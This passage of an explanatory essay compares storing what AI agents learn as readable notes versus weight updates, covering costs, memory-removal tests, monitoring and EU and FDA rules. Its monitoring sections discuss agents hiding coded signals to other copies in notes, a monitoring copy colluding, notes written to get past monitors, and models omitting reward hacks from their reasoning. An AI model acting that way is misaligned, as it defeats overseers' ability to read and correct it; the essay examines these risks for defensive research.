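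Scoring prompts on more answers reduces the effect of luck, but using a greater variety of problems can also shrink the real differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt solves 80% of geometry problems and 40% of algebra problems, while another does the reverse. Both average 60% on an even mix, so a search over the whole set would rank them equally. Gao and colleagues avoided this by training on just two problems, chosen because their scores depended most on the prompt. The resulting instructions also helped on other reasoning tests and with a larger model. A useful instruction may therefore exist even when a search fails to find it. This is another reason for developers whose agents do varied work to separate the kinds of work before the agents learn from it.

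A program can express lessons that are awkward to put into sentences, and a programmer can still read it. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write Python programs to control simulated systems. The model wrote ten programs at a time, received feedback on how the best one performed, and tried again. The programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in 15 of 19 environments, though the 15 apparently include two mazes that neither method solved. In 11 environments, the programs needed less than a tenth as many trials. They did well at managing a simulated pandemic and controlling blood sugar.

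The programs did worse on MuJoCo tasks, where the controller has to set the torque at each joint of a simulated robot. In another set of robot tasks, the program only had to set how far the robot's hand should move, and it learned in fewer trials than reinforcement learning. Language models are apparently much better at specifying hand movements than joint torques.

The comparison is deliberately uneven because Gemini had already learned from an enormous amount of text, while the reinforcement-learning systems started from random weights. It shows that a language model's existing knowledge can replace a lot of training. To find out whether a language model should store new lessons in programs or in its own weights, researchers would have to train the same model both ways.

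### The cost of reading notes again and again

An agent that performs as well with notes as with training may still cost more to run. Training costs money once per update, but notes add to the cost of every model call that includes them. A scaffold calls the model again after each tool call, so in a task with 50 tool calls the model reads the loaded notes about 50 times.

Suppose the invoice agent keeps 50,000 tokens of notes in its context and makes 1,000 calls, enough for about 20 such tasks. It would then read 50 million tokens of notes. At $4 per million input tokens, that costs $200, or 20 cents per call, before any caching discount.

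For comparison, each training stage in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* took at most one hour on a machine with eight H100 chips. The paper gives no price, but the $200 would cover those eight chip-hours at up to $25 each. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, a stage would cost at most $32, the same as 160 calls with the notes.

Either of two changes would make the notes cheaper than the training in this example. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for text it had already processed, the 1,000 readings would cost $20. If the agent instead loaded only a 6,000-token index, about the limit in Claude Code, the readings would cost $24 without any discount, plus the cost of the files it opened.

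The comparison is rough because the training price is for a small model that learned from 500 examples, while $4 per million tokens is a price for using a larger commercial model, which would cost far more to train. The firm would also have to prepare the data, test each new version and pay to run its own model. If the lessons changed every week, it would have to train every week, whereas editing a line of text costs almost nothing. Training is most likely to save money when many people use the same lessons for a long time.

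Caching also helps less if the text keeps changing. In Philip and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol processed 283 million tokens per run with one shared history and 90 million without memory. The runs with shared history cost five times as much as those without memory, even though the provider's cache covered about two thirds of their tokens. One likely reason is that the system deleted the oldest messages when the history reached its limit. Deleting them changes the beginning of the text, and providers can usually reuse a cache only if the beginning stays the same.

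Writing memories costs money too. ACE was the most expensive system in Asawa and colleagues' comparison. It cost more than three times as much as plain context and learned less than half as much. A memory that is cheap to read can still be poor value if the agent uses a lot of computation to maintain it.

### Which tasks suit text

Text is a good choice when a lesson consists of a few facts or rules and the agent can tell when to use them. Examples include the layout of a database, a firm's approval limits and the commands that run a project's tests. Storing such lessons as text probably sacrifices little capability, provided that the agent keeps different kinds of work separate and notices when a fact has changed. The same applies to calculations and many kinds of control if they are stored as programs.

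The evidence is less favourable for fine motor control, where written programs performed worse than trained controllers. Faint patterns spread over thousands of examples are also hard to capture in prose, although a separate statistical model can sometimes capture them. The invoice agent could use one to estimate how likely an invoice is to be fraudulent. In unfamiliar mathematics, part of the difficulty may be finding good instructions, so we can't tell from the present results how much a well-chosen text could teach.

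The studies leave out much of what agents may need to learn at work. None compares a frontier model learning a job through notes with the same model learning it through its weights. The sequences in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark contain between 12 and 120 problems, far fewer than an agent would meet in a year, and none requires the agent to master an entirely new field. The studies also don't test the combination that Lampinen suggests, in which an agent uses a note immediately and trains on it later.

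## Does reading the memory show what the agent has learned?

Even where learning through text reduces capability only slightly, the safety case for it depends on the assumption that people can predict an agent's behavior by reading its notes. This assumption can be false even when nobody has tried to hide anything.

### Four ways readable notes can mislead

Suppose the bookkeeper opens the invoice agent's memory and finds the note "The paper supplier's prices exclude tax." The prices actually include tax, so the agent adds it a second time and overpays. A true note can do similar damage if the agent applies it too widely, for example by treating one supplier's discount as a rule for all of them.

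Further down, she reads "Ask before paying a new supplier." The note is correct, but the agent pays new suppliers without asking, because training for speed has changed its weights. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) looks for gaps like this. An agent learns a user's preference over several sessions, and separate tests check whether it knows the preference and whether it acts on it. In one example, the agent remembers the user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

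A note can also have an effect that its plain meaning doesn't suggest. "The bookkeeper is busy at the end of the month" is harmless as a fact, but it might lead the agent to stop asking for approval in the last week, much as odd phrases in Biddulph and Carroll's cleaned prompts still caused some hacking. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether memories make assistants sycophantic or turn up in conversations where they don't belong. Memories that invited the model to validate a user's identity produced the most sycophantic answers. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories. The two abilities were only weakly correlated, so a developer can't assume that a model that uses its memory well will also ignore it when it should.

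Finally, the bookkeeper may never reach any of these notes if the memory runs to thousands of pages.

### Memory faithfulness and memory monitoring

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Ben Rank and Maksym Andriushchenko have argued that memory faithfulness and memory monitoring will probably become new areas of research. Researchers already study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and use monitors to search that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Research on memory faithfulness would similarly study whether an agent's notes reflect what drives its later behaviour. In memory monitoring, a person or another model would search the notes for warning signs. The notes can give a monitor an overview of what the agent knows, which the reasoning for a single task cannot.

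A monitor that reads an agent's memory is useful only if the notes match how the agent behaves. Otherwise, the monitor may find nothing wrong in the memory of an agent that skips approvals, or flag a note that the agent ignores.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes four checks to find out where a memory stops working. For the note about new suppliers, they would be:

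1. Preservation: is the note still in the store?
2. Access: does the system retrieve it when an invoice from a new supplier arrives?
3. Utilization: does the agent take it into account?
4. Effect: does the agent then ask for approval when it otherwise wouldn't?

The bookkeeper can answer only the first question by opening the file. The agent that overlooked pollen when planning an outing could still recall the allergy, so it had kept the information and failed at a later step.

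A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* thinks that what an agent chooses to remember probably reveals more about its values than its outputs do, and is harder to fake. This is plausible as long as nobody trains the agent on how its notes look. The post warns that an agent that sees a monitor's scores and learns from them is in effect training to get past the monitor. An agent could learn to write notes that get past a monitor in the same way, so a developer should keep the monitor's verdicts out of both the agent's memory and its training data.

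### Removing one entry at a time

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how often notes do harm by deleting them one by one. They used three of the task sequences from Asawa and colleagues' benchmark: the database questions, the patient data and the software bugs. They tested four systems. Mem0 and ACE also took part in the benchmark's original comparison, while Trace2Skill and SkillOpt turn records of past work into skill files. The test has four steps:

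1. Let the agent work through the first part of a sequence, then freeze its memory. With the database, this happens after question 30 of 40.
2. Split the memory into single claims, since some systems write much longer entries than others.
3. Run the later tasks with the full memory, and run them again with one claim removed.
4. Repeat this pair of runs until there are five pairs for each claim.

The effect of a claim a is then

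effect of a = average over the later tasks in which the agent would see a of (score with the full memory − score without a)

Huang and Ma call a claim harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect is below zero. With five pairs, the interval is

mean difference ± 2.776 × standard deviation / √5

Suppose removing one claim gives differences of −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.05. The mean is −0.03 and the interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.01, so the claim counts as harmful. Removing another claim gives 0.04, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.10. The mean is also −0.03, but the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.03, so this claim doesn't count as harmful. The test misses some claims that do harm only occasionally.

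The share of harmful claims was 12 to 13% for Mem0, 19 to 23% for ACE, 26 to 28% for SkillOpt and 26 to 33% for Trace2Skill. The test would flag about 2.5% of claims that have no effect as harmful by chance, so even Mem0's rate is well above chance. All runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might be better at ignoring bad notes.

Some harmful claims relied on information that the agent no longer had when it reused them. Others did not fit the later tasks or had become outdated. In the coding sequence, the agent learned from bugs in one project and was tested on bugs from another, so someone who checked the notes only for accuracy would have approved a claim that was true of the first project even if it misled the agent in the second.

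### What a removal test can find

A removal test deletes a note and measures how the agent's behavior changes, which a person reading the note would have to guess. If the invoice agent ignores "Ask before paying a new supplier", deleting that note changes nothing. If deleting the note about the busy bookkeeper makes the agent start asking for approval at the end of the month, the note had an effect that its wording didn't reveal.

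However, comparing task scores, as Huang and Ma did, can miss a harmful note. If the invoice agent is scored on the number of invoices it processes per hour, a note that leads it to skip approvals will look helpful. To find that note, the developer would have to count the agent's requests for approval.

Testing notes one at a time also gives misleading results when the notes interact. The table shows how many of 100 large payments the invoice agent asks about in two invented cases. In the first, both notes exempt regular suppliers from approval. In the second, one note exempts regular suppliers and the other lists the paper supplier, which sends most of the large invoices, as a regular supplier.

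| Notes in memory | Two notes with the same content | Two notes that work together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the first | 60 | 92 |
| Only the second | 60 | 92 |
| Neither | 92 | 92 |

Removing either duplicate note alone has no effect, so the test suggests that neither matters, although together they prevent 32 requests. Removing either of the notes that work together restores all 32 requests, so each appears responsible for the full effect. One of these is the list of regular suppliers, which is accurate and which the firm may want to keep.

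The developer could test combinations of claims, but the number of task attempts grows quickly. Suppose a memory holds 200 claims, and each version of the memory needs five runs of ten tasks. Removing the claims one at a time takes 10,000 task attempts, plus 50 with the full memory. Removing every pair takes almost a million, because there are 19,900 pairs. The developer could instead remove all the notes on one subject, such as approvals, and test them separately only if the agent's behaviour changes. This would take fewer attempts and catch the duplicates, but it could miss two notes whose effects cancel each other out.

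Sometimes a behaviour comes from many notes together. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal memory contamination, in which harmless memories from earlier tasks build up and affect an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones. Removing a single note might then barely change the behaviour. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends comparing an agent that has its accumulated memory with a matched copy whose memory is reset. If only the agent with accumulated memory skips approvals, that memory is the cause, but the developer still has to find out which part.

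### Deciding which notes to keep

To reduce the number of harmful notes, Huang and Ma propose a system called RIKA (Reliable Knowledge Acquisition), which checks the claims an agent writes down before the agent can use them. A claim must be based on feedback from the environment, such as a tool's output or an error message, and not just on the agent's own reasoning. If the feedback directly establishes a claim, RIKA admits it to the agent's notes after the current batch of tasks. If the claim goes further than what the agent observed, RIKA holds it back until later tasks support it.

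RIKA updates its count of the evidence for each claim after every batch, normally five tasks:

new evidence = old evidence + supporting cases − contradicting cases

RIKA adds a directly established claim to its notes at a count of 1 and any other claim at a count of 3. Suppose the accounting program confirms that the date 03/04 on an invoice from a French supplier means 3 April. RIKA adds "This supplier put the day first on this invoice" to the notes. "All European suppliers put the day first" also has a count of 1, so RIKA leaves it out until two more suppliers who put the day first bring the count to 3. If a Hungarian supplier then sends an invoice with the year first, the count falls to 2. RIKA leaves the claim out of the next version of the notes but keeps it on record in case more support arrives.

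If a claim stays below its threshold for three batches in a row, RIKA deletes it. A new generalization therefore has about 15 tasks to gather enough support. This works for lessons that come up every week, but not for a lesson about a type of fraud that the firm sees twice a year. RIKA would probably delete that lesson each time, although it could be worth more than all the others. The firm could avoid this by letting the bookkeeper admit rare lessons herself.

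Huang and Ma also ran the removal test on RIKA and on versions with different admission rules. The table gives the results for two of the three sequences.

| Admission rule | Harmful claims (database) | Score (database) | Harmful claims (software bugs) | Score (software bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIKA's rule | 3.7% | 0.281 | 5.7% | 0.575 |
| Admit every claim immediately | 22.1% | 0.225 | 20.1% | 0.540 |
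| Make every claim wait | 5.9% | 0.265 | 6.9% | 0.557 |
| Choose at random | 14.2% | 0.249 | 15.2% | 0.549 |

Waiting keeps out most of the harmful claims, but making every claim wait lowers the scores because the agent can't use facts it has already established. RIKA's rate of 3.7% is not far above the 2.5% that the test would produce by chance.

The percentages count claims but don't measure how much damage each one does. The effect on scores gives a better idea of the total damage. When Huang and Ma added the admission step to Trace2Skill, its database score rose from 0.158 to 0.224. Each trial query lowers an agent's score by one fifteenth of a point, so this gain is equivalent to saving about one query per question. SkillOpt's gain was equivalent to saving about two thirds of a query. On the software bugs, its score rose only from 0.567 to 0.573.

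RIKA had the best average score over all six sequences with each of four language models. With GPT-5.4 it scored 0.232, compared with 0.183 for keeping the whole history. In the benchmark's original comparison, keeping the whole history had beaten every memory system, so this result suggests that careful selection can make written notes worth having. But RIKA came first in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and sequence. With GPT-5.4, for example, Mem0 did better on the database.

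RIKA also depends on a language model to judge whether new feedback supports a claim. In these experiments, the same model did the tasks and judged the evidence, so it could misread the same feedback twice. Someone who manipulates the feedback could also make a false claim look well supported. The Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence advises developers never to trust long-term memory blindly or let critical operations, such as transferring money, depend on it alone.

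*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes three ways to decide what a memory keeps. A developer can set fixed rules, have a language model decide case by case, or train the system to decide from feedback on how well the agent performs. RIKA combines fixed thresholds with a language model's judgements. Learned decisions may work better, but they make the system somewhat hard to inspect again, which storing memory as text was supposed to avoid. If training for speed teaches the invoice agent not to record rejected payments, the bookkeeper won't see that those records are missing, even if every note in the memory is readable and true.

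Revising a memory can also damage it. The paper warns that summarizing notes, merging duplicates and resolving conflicts may overwrite earlier records or change whether they still count as evidence. RIKA partly avoids this by rebuilding its notes from the stored claims after each batch instead of editing the previous text. Its records contain each claim's source and evidence count, but the notes the agent reads leave these out, so a reviewer should look at the records as well.

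When a reviewer deletes something, summaries based on it may remain. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original text was not enough. Every method that also handled material derived from it removed the worst of what was left.

### How the system chooses which notes to show

An agent with a large memory usually sees only part of it during a task. Many systems choose that part by comparing embeddings, a kind of search that *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes as hard to interpret.

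Suppose the invoice agent's system loads the ten notes closest to each request. In January, the firm's bookkeeper writes a note telling the agent to ask before it pays any invoice over €3,000. When an invoice arrives from the paper supplier, the note ranks fourth, so the agent sees it. By June the agent has written 30 more notes about paper deliveries, many of which resemble the supplier's invoices more closely. The bookkeeper's note now ranks 25th for those invoices, so the agent no longer sees it, although she can still find it unchanged in the file. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

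This kind of search also complicates removal tests. When Huang and Ma removed a claim, they kept the other retrieved notes the same to measure only that claim's effect. In normal use, the eleventh note would move up to fill the gap and could change the agent's behaviour too. Huang and Ma also left out claims that the system never retrieved during the test, but such a claim could still cause trouble in a different kind of task.

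A developer can record which notes the system loads for each task. The bookkeeper could then see that the approval rule stopped appearing in May, although the record wouldn't explain the ranking. The scaffold can also load important rules every time, without a search. An index like Claude Code's avoids some of the problem, but it may become too long in a large memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work since 2022, lists causally grounded retrieval as an open challenge. This would presumably mean selecting notes by how they affect the outcome of a task, not just by how closely they resemble the task.

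### More text than anyone can read

*Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes that an agent writes ten notes a day of 1,000 tokens each, or about 2.5 million tokens in a year of 250 working days. That is nearly 1.9 million words, which would take about 125 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A company with 50 such agents would need more than three full-time employees just to read the notes.

An AI safety researcher who answered a survey on continual learning doubted that anyone could verify that an agent isn't using ordinary text to send signals to other copies of itself. People might not be able to interpret the text. There might also be so much of it that people could hardly review it, in which case the agent wouldn't need to disguise its signals.

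*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that other language models could do much of this reading and might notice highly concerning changes in an agent's goals before anything dangerous happens. This is a good answer to the problem of volume, because at $4 per million tokens a model can read the year's notes for $10, and a company could afford to have several models read them. They would probably notice an undisguised message to other copies.

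Reading the memory is less likely to reveal coded signals, such as a message conveyed through the order in which an agent lists suppliers. If a second copy of the agent monitors the notes, it might recognize the code but cooperate with the agent instead of reporting it. An older and weaker model is less likely to cooperate but may not notice the code. Developers could estimate how much a monitor misses by planting signals in the notes and counting how many it reports, though this tests only the kinds of signal they think of. They could also have a different model rewrite the notes, which would destroy codes that depend on exact wording or order but might also lose useful details. Another respondent to the survey suggested giving the monitor read-only access to the memory, so that it cannot use the memory to send messages back.

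Someone also has to check the notes that the monitor flags. If it wrongly flags 1% of notes, the invoice agent's 2,500 notes produce about 25 false alarms a year, which the bookkeeper can easily check. A provider with 1,000 such agents would get 25,000. The provider could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor would then miss more real problems. It could instead reserve human review for notes that affect payments, approvals or the agent's own goals. A model would first have to identify those notes, and the note about the busy bookkeeper doesn't mention payments, approvals or goals.

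## What would lead developers to choose the safer designs

Developers today store what agents learn as text mostly for practical reasons, such as easier debugging and simpler upgrades. They may stop doing so when a less readable method starts to work better.

### How text could become the default

One hopeful argument relies on path dependence, which means that early choices change what later choices cost. Suppose text memory becomes good enough for an agent to work on the same project for months. Programmers then write scaffolds that expect notes made of sentences, and find ways for several agents to share them. Engineers get used to searching the notes whenever an agent makes a mistake. A new method that stores memories as vectors or weight changes would break these tools and habits, so a slight improvement in performance would not be enough to make a company adopt it. Roughly, the company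 switches if

value of the better performance > cost of rebuilding the tools + value of what people do with readable notes

Suppose an opaque memory would save a company $1 million a year in computing. In its first year the company has one product, and rebuilding its tools would cost $300,000, which the savings would cover in about four months. Three years later the company also has a monitor that reads the notes, a large collection of shared skill files, and customers who write their own instructions. Rebuilding would now cost $5 million, which the savings would take five years to cover, and by then the company would probably have replaced the method.

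The same process would protect an opaque method if it became established first, so some safety researchers want to improve text memory now, while agents' long-term memory is still fairly primitive.

The argument has two weaknesses. Developers only have to rebuild once, so a large enough advantage will outweigh the work involved, and coding agents are making software easier to rewrite. A company can also add an opaque method while keeping the readable one. For example, it could keep an agent's notes and also train an adapter on the same conversations, much as Engram's founders want to combine trained weights with notes. No tools would break, so the company would have little reason not to do this, but the notes would then contain only part of what the agent had learned.

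### What readable reasoning suggests

Supporters of the argument compare memory with reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, established the practice of training models to reason at length in words before they answer. Developers now use this reasoning to find bugs and monitor their models, so reasoning in vectors would have to be considerably better to replace it. In 2026, safety researchers still described readable reasoning as normal practice.

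This fits the path-dependence argument, but a simpler explanation is that reasoning in vectors had not worked very well by early 2026, so developers had little reason to switch to it, even if switching would have been easy. We will learn how strong the barrier to switching is only when an opaque method clearly performs better.

Codex's compaction is a better test because its partly encrypted method was more efficient than a written summary. Only the model had to read the summary, so OpenAI could replace it without affecting anything its customers had built. Instruction files that customers write and edit would be much harder to replace.

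If this explanation is right, readable reasoning is less secure than it seems. OpenAI showed o1 users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so few outside tools could come to depend on the full version.

Reasoning can also become less informative while staying in words. The reasoning of Biddulph and Carroll's trained models often omitted the hacks the models were using. Similarly, a company could keep a notes file because customers like it, while the agent learns mostly outside that file.

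### Making the safer methods better

The most direct way to influence developers is to give them a safer method that works well. Training models to write better notes and improving prompt optimization would both help.

Another proposal is to let an agent learn without limits but restrict how much that learning can change its answers. At each word of an answer, the scaffold measures the KL divergence between the agent's probabilities for the next word and those of the version that developers tested before release. When the sum of these divergences passes a limit, the tested version writes the rest of the answer.

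Suppose the limit for the invoice agent is 10. Each ordinary word adds 0.01, and each real departure, such as rejecting an invoice that the tested version would have paid, adds 2. In a 300-word answer, the ordinary words add 3, which leaves room for three departures. Training under this limit might teach the agent to depart from the tested version only where its experience matters most. But a single departure is enough to pay a fraudster, so the limit would not prevent every serious mistake.

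In a variant, the agent that has learned takes no direct part in the task. It writes brief general advice, such as "Compare a new supplier's bank details with the company register", and the tested version does the work with this advice in its context. A person could read everything that passes from one to the other. The researchers who suggested these two designs are unsure whether either is feasible, partly because running two models on every task may cost too much.

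### When safer methods speed up progress

Research like this is an example of differential development, which means advancing safer versions of a technology faster than less safe ones. This is difficult because improving a safe method also makes it more capable.

Developers have adopted safer designs before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models safe and obedient enough to release to the public. OpenAI's o1 model led developers to adopt reasoning that people can read. Both probably also sped up progress towards dangerous abilities. Models trained in these ways are better than many alternatives that developers might have built, but it is hard to say whether avoiding those alternatives was worth the faster progress.

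Text memory could also speed up the use of agents, because companies will give them more jobs sooner if someone makes it work for projects that last months. Suppose a research project lowers the chance that the first highly capable agents learn in a form people can't read from 60% to 50%, but also makes those agents arrive a year earlier. Whether the project is worthwhile depends on how much progress safety researchers could have made in that year. Nobody can estimate the change in probability or the speedup with much confidence.

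For this reason, the researchers who favour differential development want anyone who starts such a project to explain why it will not speed up progress overall, or why the benefit justifies the acceleration. This is sensible advice, but people who have already decided to do a project will usually find such an explanation.

### What safety researchers expect

Ten AI safety researchers responded to a 2026 survey about continual learning. They included Alex Mallen of Redwood Research and Nikola Jurkovic of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. One respondent asked the organisers not to publish their answers. Every question was optional, so some results come from only six or seven people.

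| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will continual-learning agents be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 thought this less than 50% likely, and 3 of these put it under 30% |
| Will the first transformative AI be a continual learner? | 4 of 6 thought this more than 50% likely, and 3 of these put it above 70% |
| Will continual learners built on language models reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 said yes |
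| Will such reflection change the goals of early transformative systems significantly? | 3 of 7 said yes |

Transformative AI here means AI that can do, without supervision, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or account for more than half of all wages.

The researchers agreed on very little. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Of the 18 numerical questions, only three had every answer on the same side of the midpoint. In one of them, everyone expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to retrain a model for harmful purposes.

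These results are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The seven people who answered the first question were not a random sample of safety researchers. Even if they had been, the true share of researchers with that view could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%, at 95% confidence. The organisers also call the survey fairly low-effort.

Most respondents doubted that differential development would help safety more than it helped capabilities. However, the organisers substantially changed their proposals between the survey and publication, and don't know whether respondents would be equally sceptical of the new ones.

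One respondent argued that either one way of learning works better than the others or it doesn't, and that so many people are looking for it that a single group is unlikely to change the result. This objection applies to almost any proposal, and it is strong where one method is far ahead. If Byrnes is right that nobody can master a new science through notes, companies that want AI scientists will train the weights, however good the tools for text become.

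The objection is weaker where the methods perform about equally well. Storing facts and rules about a particular job as text seems to sacrifice little capability, so small differences in convenience could determine which method developers use. A safety group might have some influence on that choice if it released a good free program for storing, checking and sharing notes.

### Advocacy and measurement

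Advocacy takes fewer resources than building a new method and carries less risk of speeding up AI progress. The safety argument for readable reasoning is well known, but fewer people have thought about whether memory should be readable too. A team designing a memory system may not realize that this choice affects safety. If so, explaining it early could change the design with very little effort. Once the team has found that an opaque method would save a lot of money, an explanation alone probably won't be enough.

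A benchmark could make the comparison more concrete. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark measures how well agents learn, and a second score could measure how well people can tell what they learned. One way to calculate it would be to have a reader predict the agent's behaviour before and after seeing an update:

readability = (correct predictions with the update − correct predictions without it) / (number of cases − correct predictions without it)

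Suppose a reader has to predict whether the invoice agent will ask for approval on each of 100 invoices. She gets 60 right without seeing what the agent has learned and 90 right after reading its notes. The notes cut her errors from 40 to 10, so they score 30/40, or 0.75. If the agent had learned through its weights instead, she might get 62 right after studying the changes to them, for a score of 2/40, or 0.05.

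A benchmark could help because researchers find it easier to improve what they can measure, and a developer might hesitate to release a system that scored much worse than its predecessor. But a benchmark can also draw attention to trivial differences. Two teams might compete over whether their systems' notes score 0.75 or 0.78, when the important difference for safety is between either of those scores and 0.05. Reporting results in a few broad classes instead of as exact scores would discourage this.

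The benchmark should also score readability separately from task performance. If it averaged the two, a developer could make up for unreadable memory with better task performance. Any readability score would become less reliable if developers trained agents to do well on it. An agent might learn to write notes that explain how it handles the kinds of invoice in the test but omit how it handles rarer ones.

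### What customers can demand

Companies that buy agents have their own reasons to want readable memory. If an auditor asks why an agent paid an invoice twice, for example, the bookkeeper may find the answer in the agent's notes.

Customers may also need to delete what an agent has learned. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A firm can erase data from notes much more easily than from a model like Composer.

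Demand for deletion would not necessarily lead suppliers to store what a system learns as text, because a supplier could also delete an adapter trained for a single customer. Demand for audits comes closer to requiring text, but a supplier could satisfy many auditors with a log of what the agent did, which would not show what it had learned.

Customers also can't easily check what they are buying. An agent that keeps readable notes may learn through changes to its weights as well, and most buyers would notice only that it was improving. Buyers could ask for contracts that require the supplier to disclose every lasting change to the agent and let them take its memory to a competitor. Large customers such as banks and hospitals might get such terms, but a firm with ten employees usually has to accept the standard contract.

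One survey respondent thinks companies' concern for their own products has already slowed continual learning. A developer doesn't know what users will write, so it can't be sure how a model that learns from them will behave. This uncertainty gives companies a commercial reason to limit and test updates, but a weaker reason to make them readable.

### The European rule for systems that keep learning

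The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, has a rule for systems that keep learning after release. The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet these requirements.

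Under the EU's AI Act, a substantially modified AI system legally counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

If every lesson counted as a substantial modification, a system that learned daily would need a new assessment every day. *Article 43*, the provision on conformity assessment that the European Commission publishes online, makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule's purpose, adds that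 the provider must also have assessed the change at that time.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for shop jobs. It could declare that it will retrain the software every month on new applications for the same jobs. It could also promise that accuracy on a fixed test will stay above 85% and that the shares of men and women on the shortlist will stay within set limits. A new version that met these conditions would probably not need another assessment.

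In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's personnel department uses such software to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear, such as when ordinary retraining makes the software less accurate for one group of applicants, or when the supplier replaces the language model inside it.

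### What the rule encourages

The exception favours bounded learning over readable learning. A provider that sets limits and tests for each update can describe them in its documentation, whereas one that lets its system change without limits can hardly describe the result in advance. But the software that ranks applicants could stay within its declared limits even if nobody can read the changes to its weights.

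Text memory gets no special treatment. CERRE's list of changes that may affect a system's risks includes new tools and revised system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) as well as fine-tuning. If an agent wrote itself a skill file that gave it a new ability, that could in principle require a new assessment.

Providers can also partly control how strict the limits are. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because a provider that foresees more changes will need fewer assessments later. In the Commission's copy of Article 43, providers of recruitment software assess their own systems, without an outside body. A company could therefore declare generous limits, but the changes must still stay within what its risk assessment covered.

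CERRE wants the Commission to publish clearer criteria and examples of changes that do and do not count. This would help careful companies plan. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from repeating fewer assessments. CERRE describes its research as independent.

The rule covers only some of the agents in use. It probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent, because paying a firm's bills is not one of the listed high-risk purposes. It usually doesn't cover general-purpose assistants either, and they have no first assessment to compare later changes with.

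An assistant that keeps learning could widen this gap. Suppose a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and the personnel department often asks it to compare applicants. Over a year, the assistant learns which applicants the department prefers and starts to recommend people. It now functions as a recruitment system, although nobody decided to build one. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

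### Later deadlines and an outdated text

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's requirements for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

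The Omnibus also changed Article 43, and the Commission's online copy carries a notice that it does not yet include the changes. The exception for learning systems has probably survived, since the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the Omnibus mainly postponed deadlines and simplified procedures and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. A developer relying on the exception should still check the official amended text.

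The postponement reduces the pressure on developers for now. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications, so companies were designing memory systems without knowing exactly how regulators would treat them.

A transitional rule may also weaken the incentive. Legal 500 explains that high-risk systems already on the market before the cutoff date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. Suppose a recruitment agent goes on sale in mid-2027 and keeps learning every day. By 2029 it might behave very differently, but its provider could argue that its design has not changed because learning was always part of it. If regulators accepted this, companies would have a reason to release learning systems before the cutoff date.

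### Approved changes in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a similar arrangement for medical devices. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying for permission each time. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

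A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose a company makes software that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The protocol could require the company to test each new version on 1,000 scans not used for training, and to release it under the plan only if it finds at least as many strokes as the approved version and raises no more false alarms. The plan doesn't cover changing the software to find tumours as well.

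The plan lets the manufacturer release updates faster in return for stating the limits of those updates beforehand. This makes it a good precedent for bounded updates, and the FDA has already authorized devices with such plans. As in Europe, however, the retrained network can be completely opaque as long as it passes the tests.

A plan is also much easier to write for a device with one task and a correct answer for every scan. The developer of a general office agent can't list everything the agent may learn or specify a test for each lesson. But the developer could write plans for the parts of the work where mistakes are most expensive, such as payments, and prevent the agent from learning anything new about those parts outside the plans.

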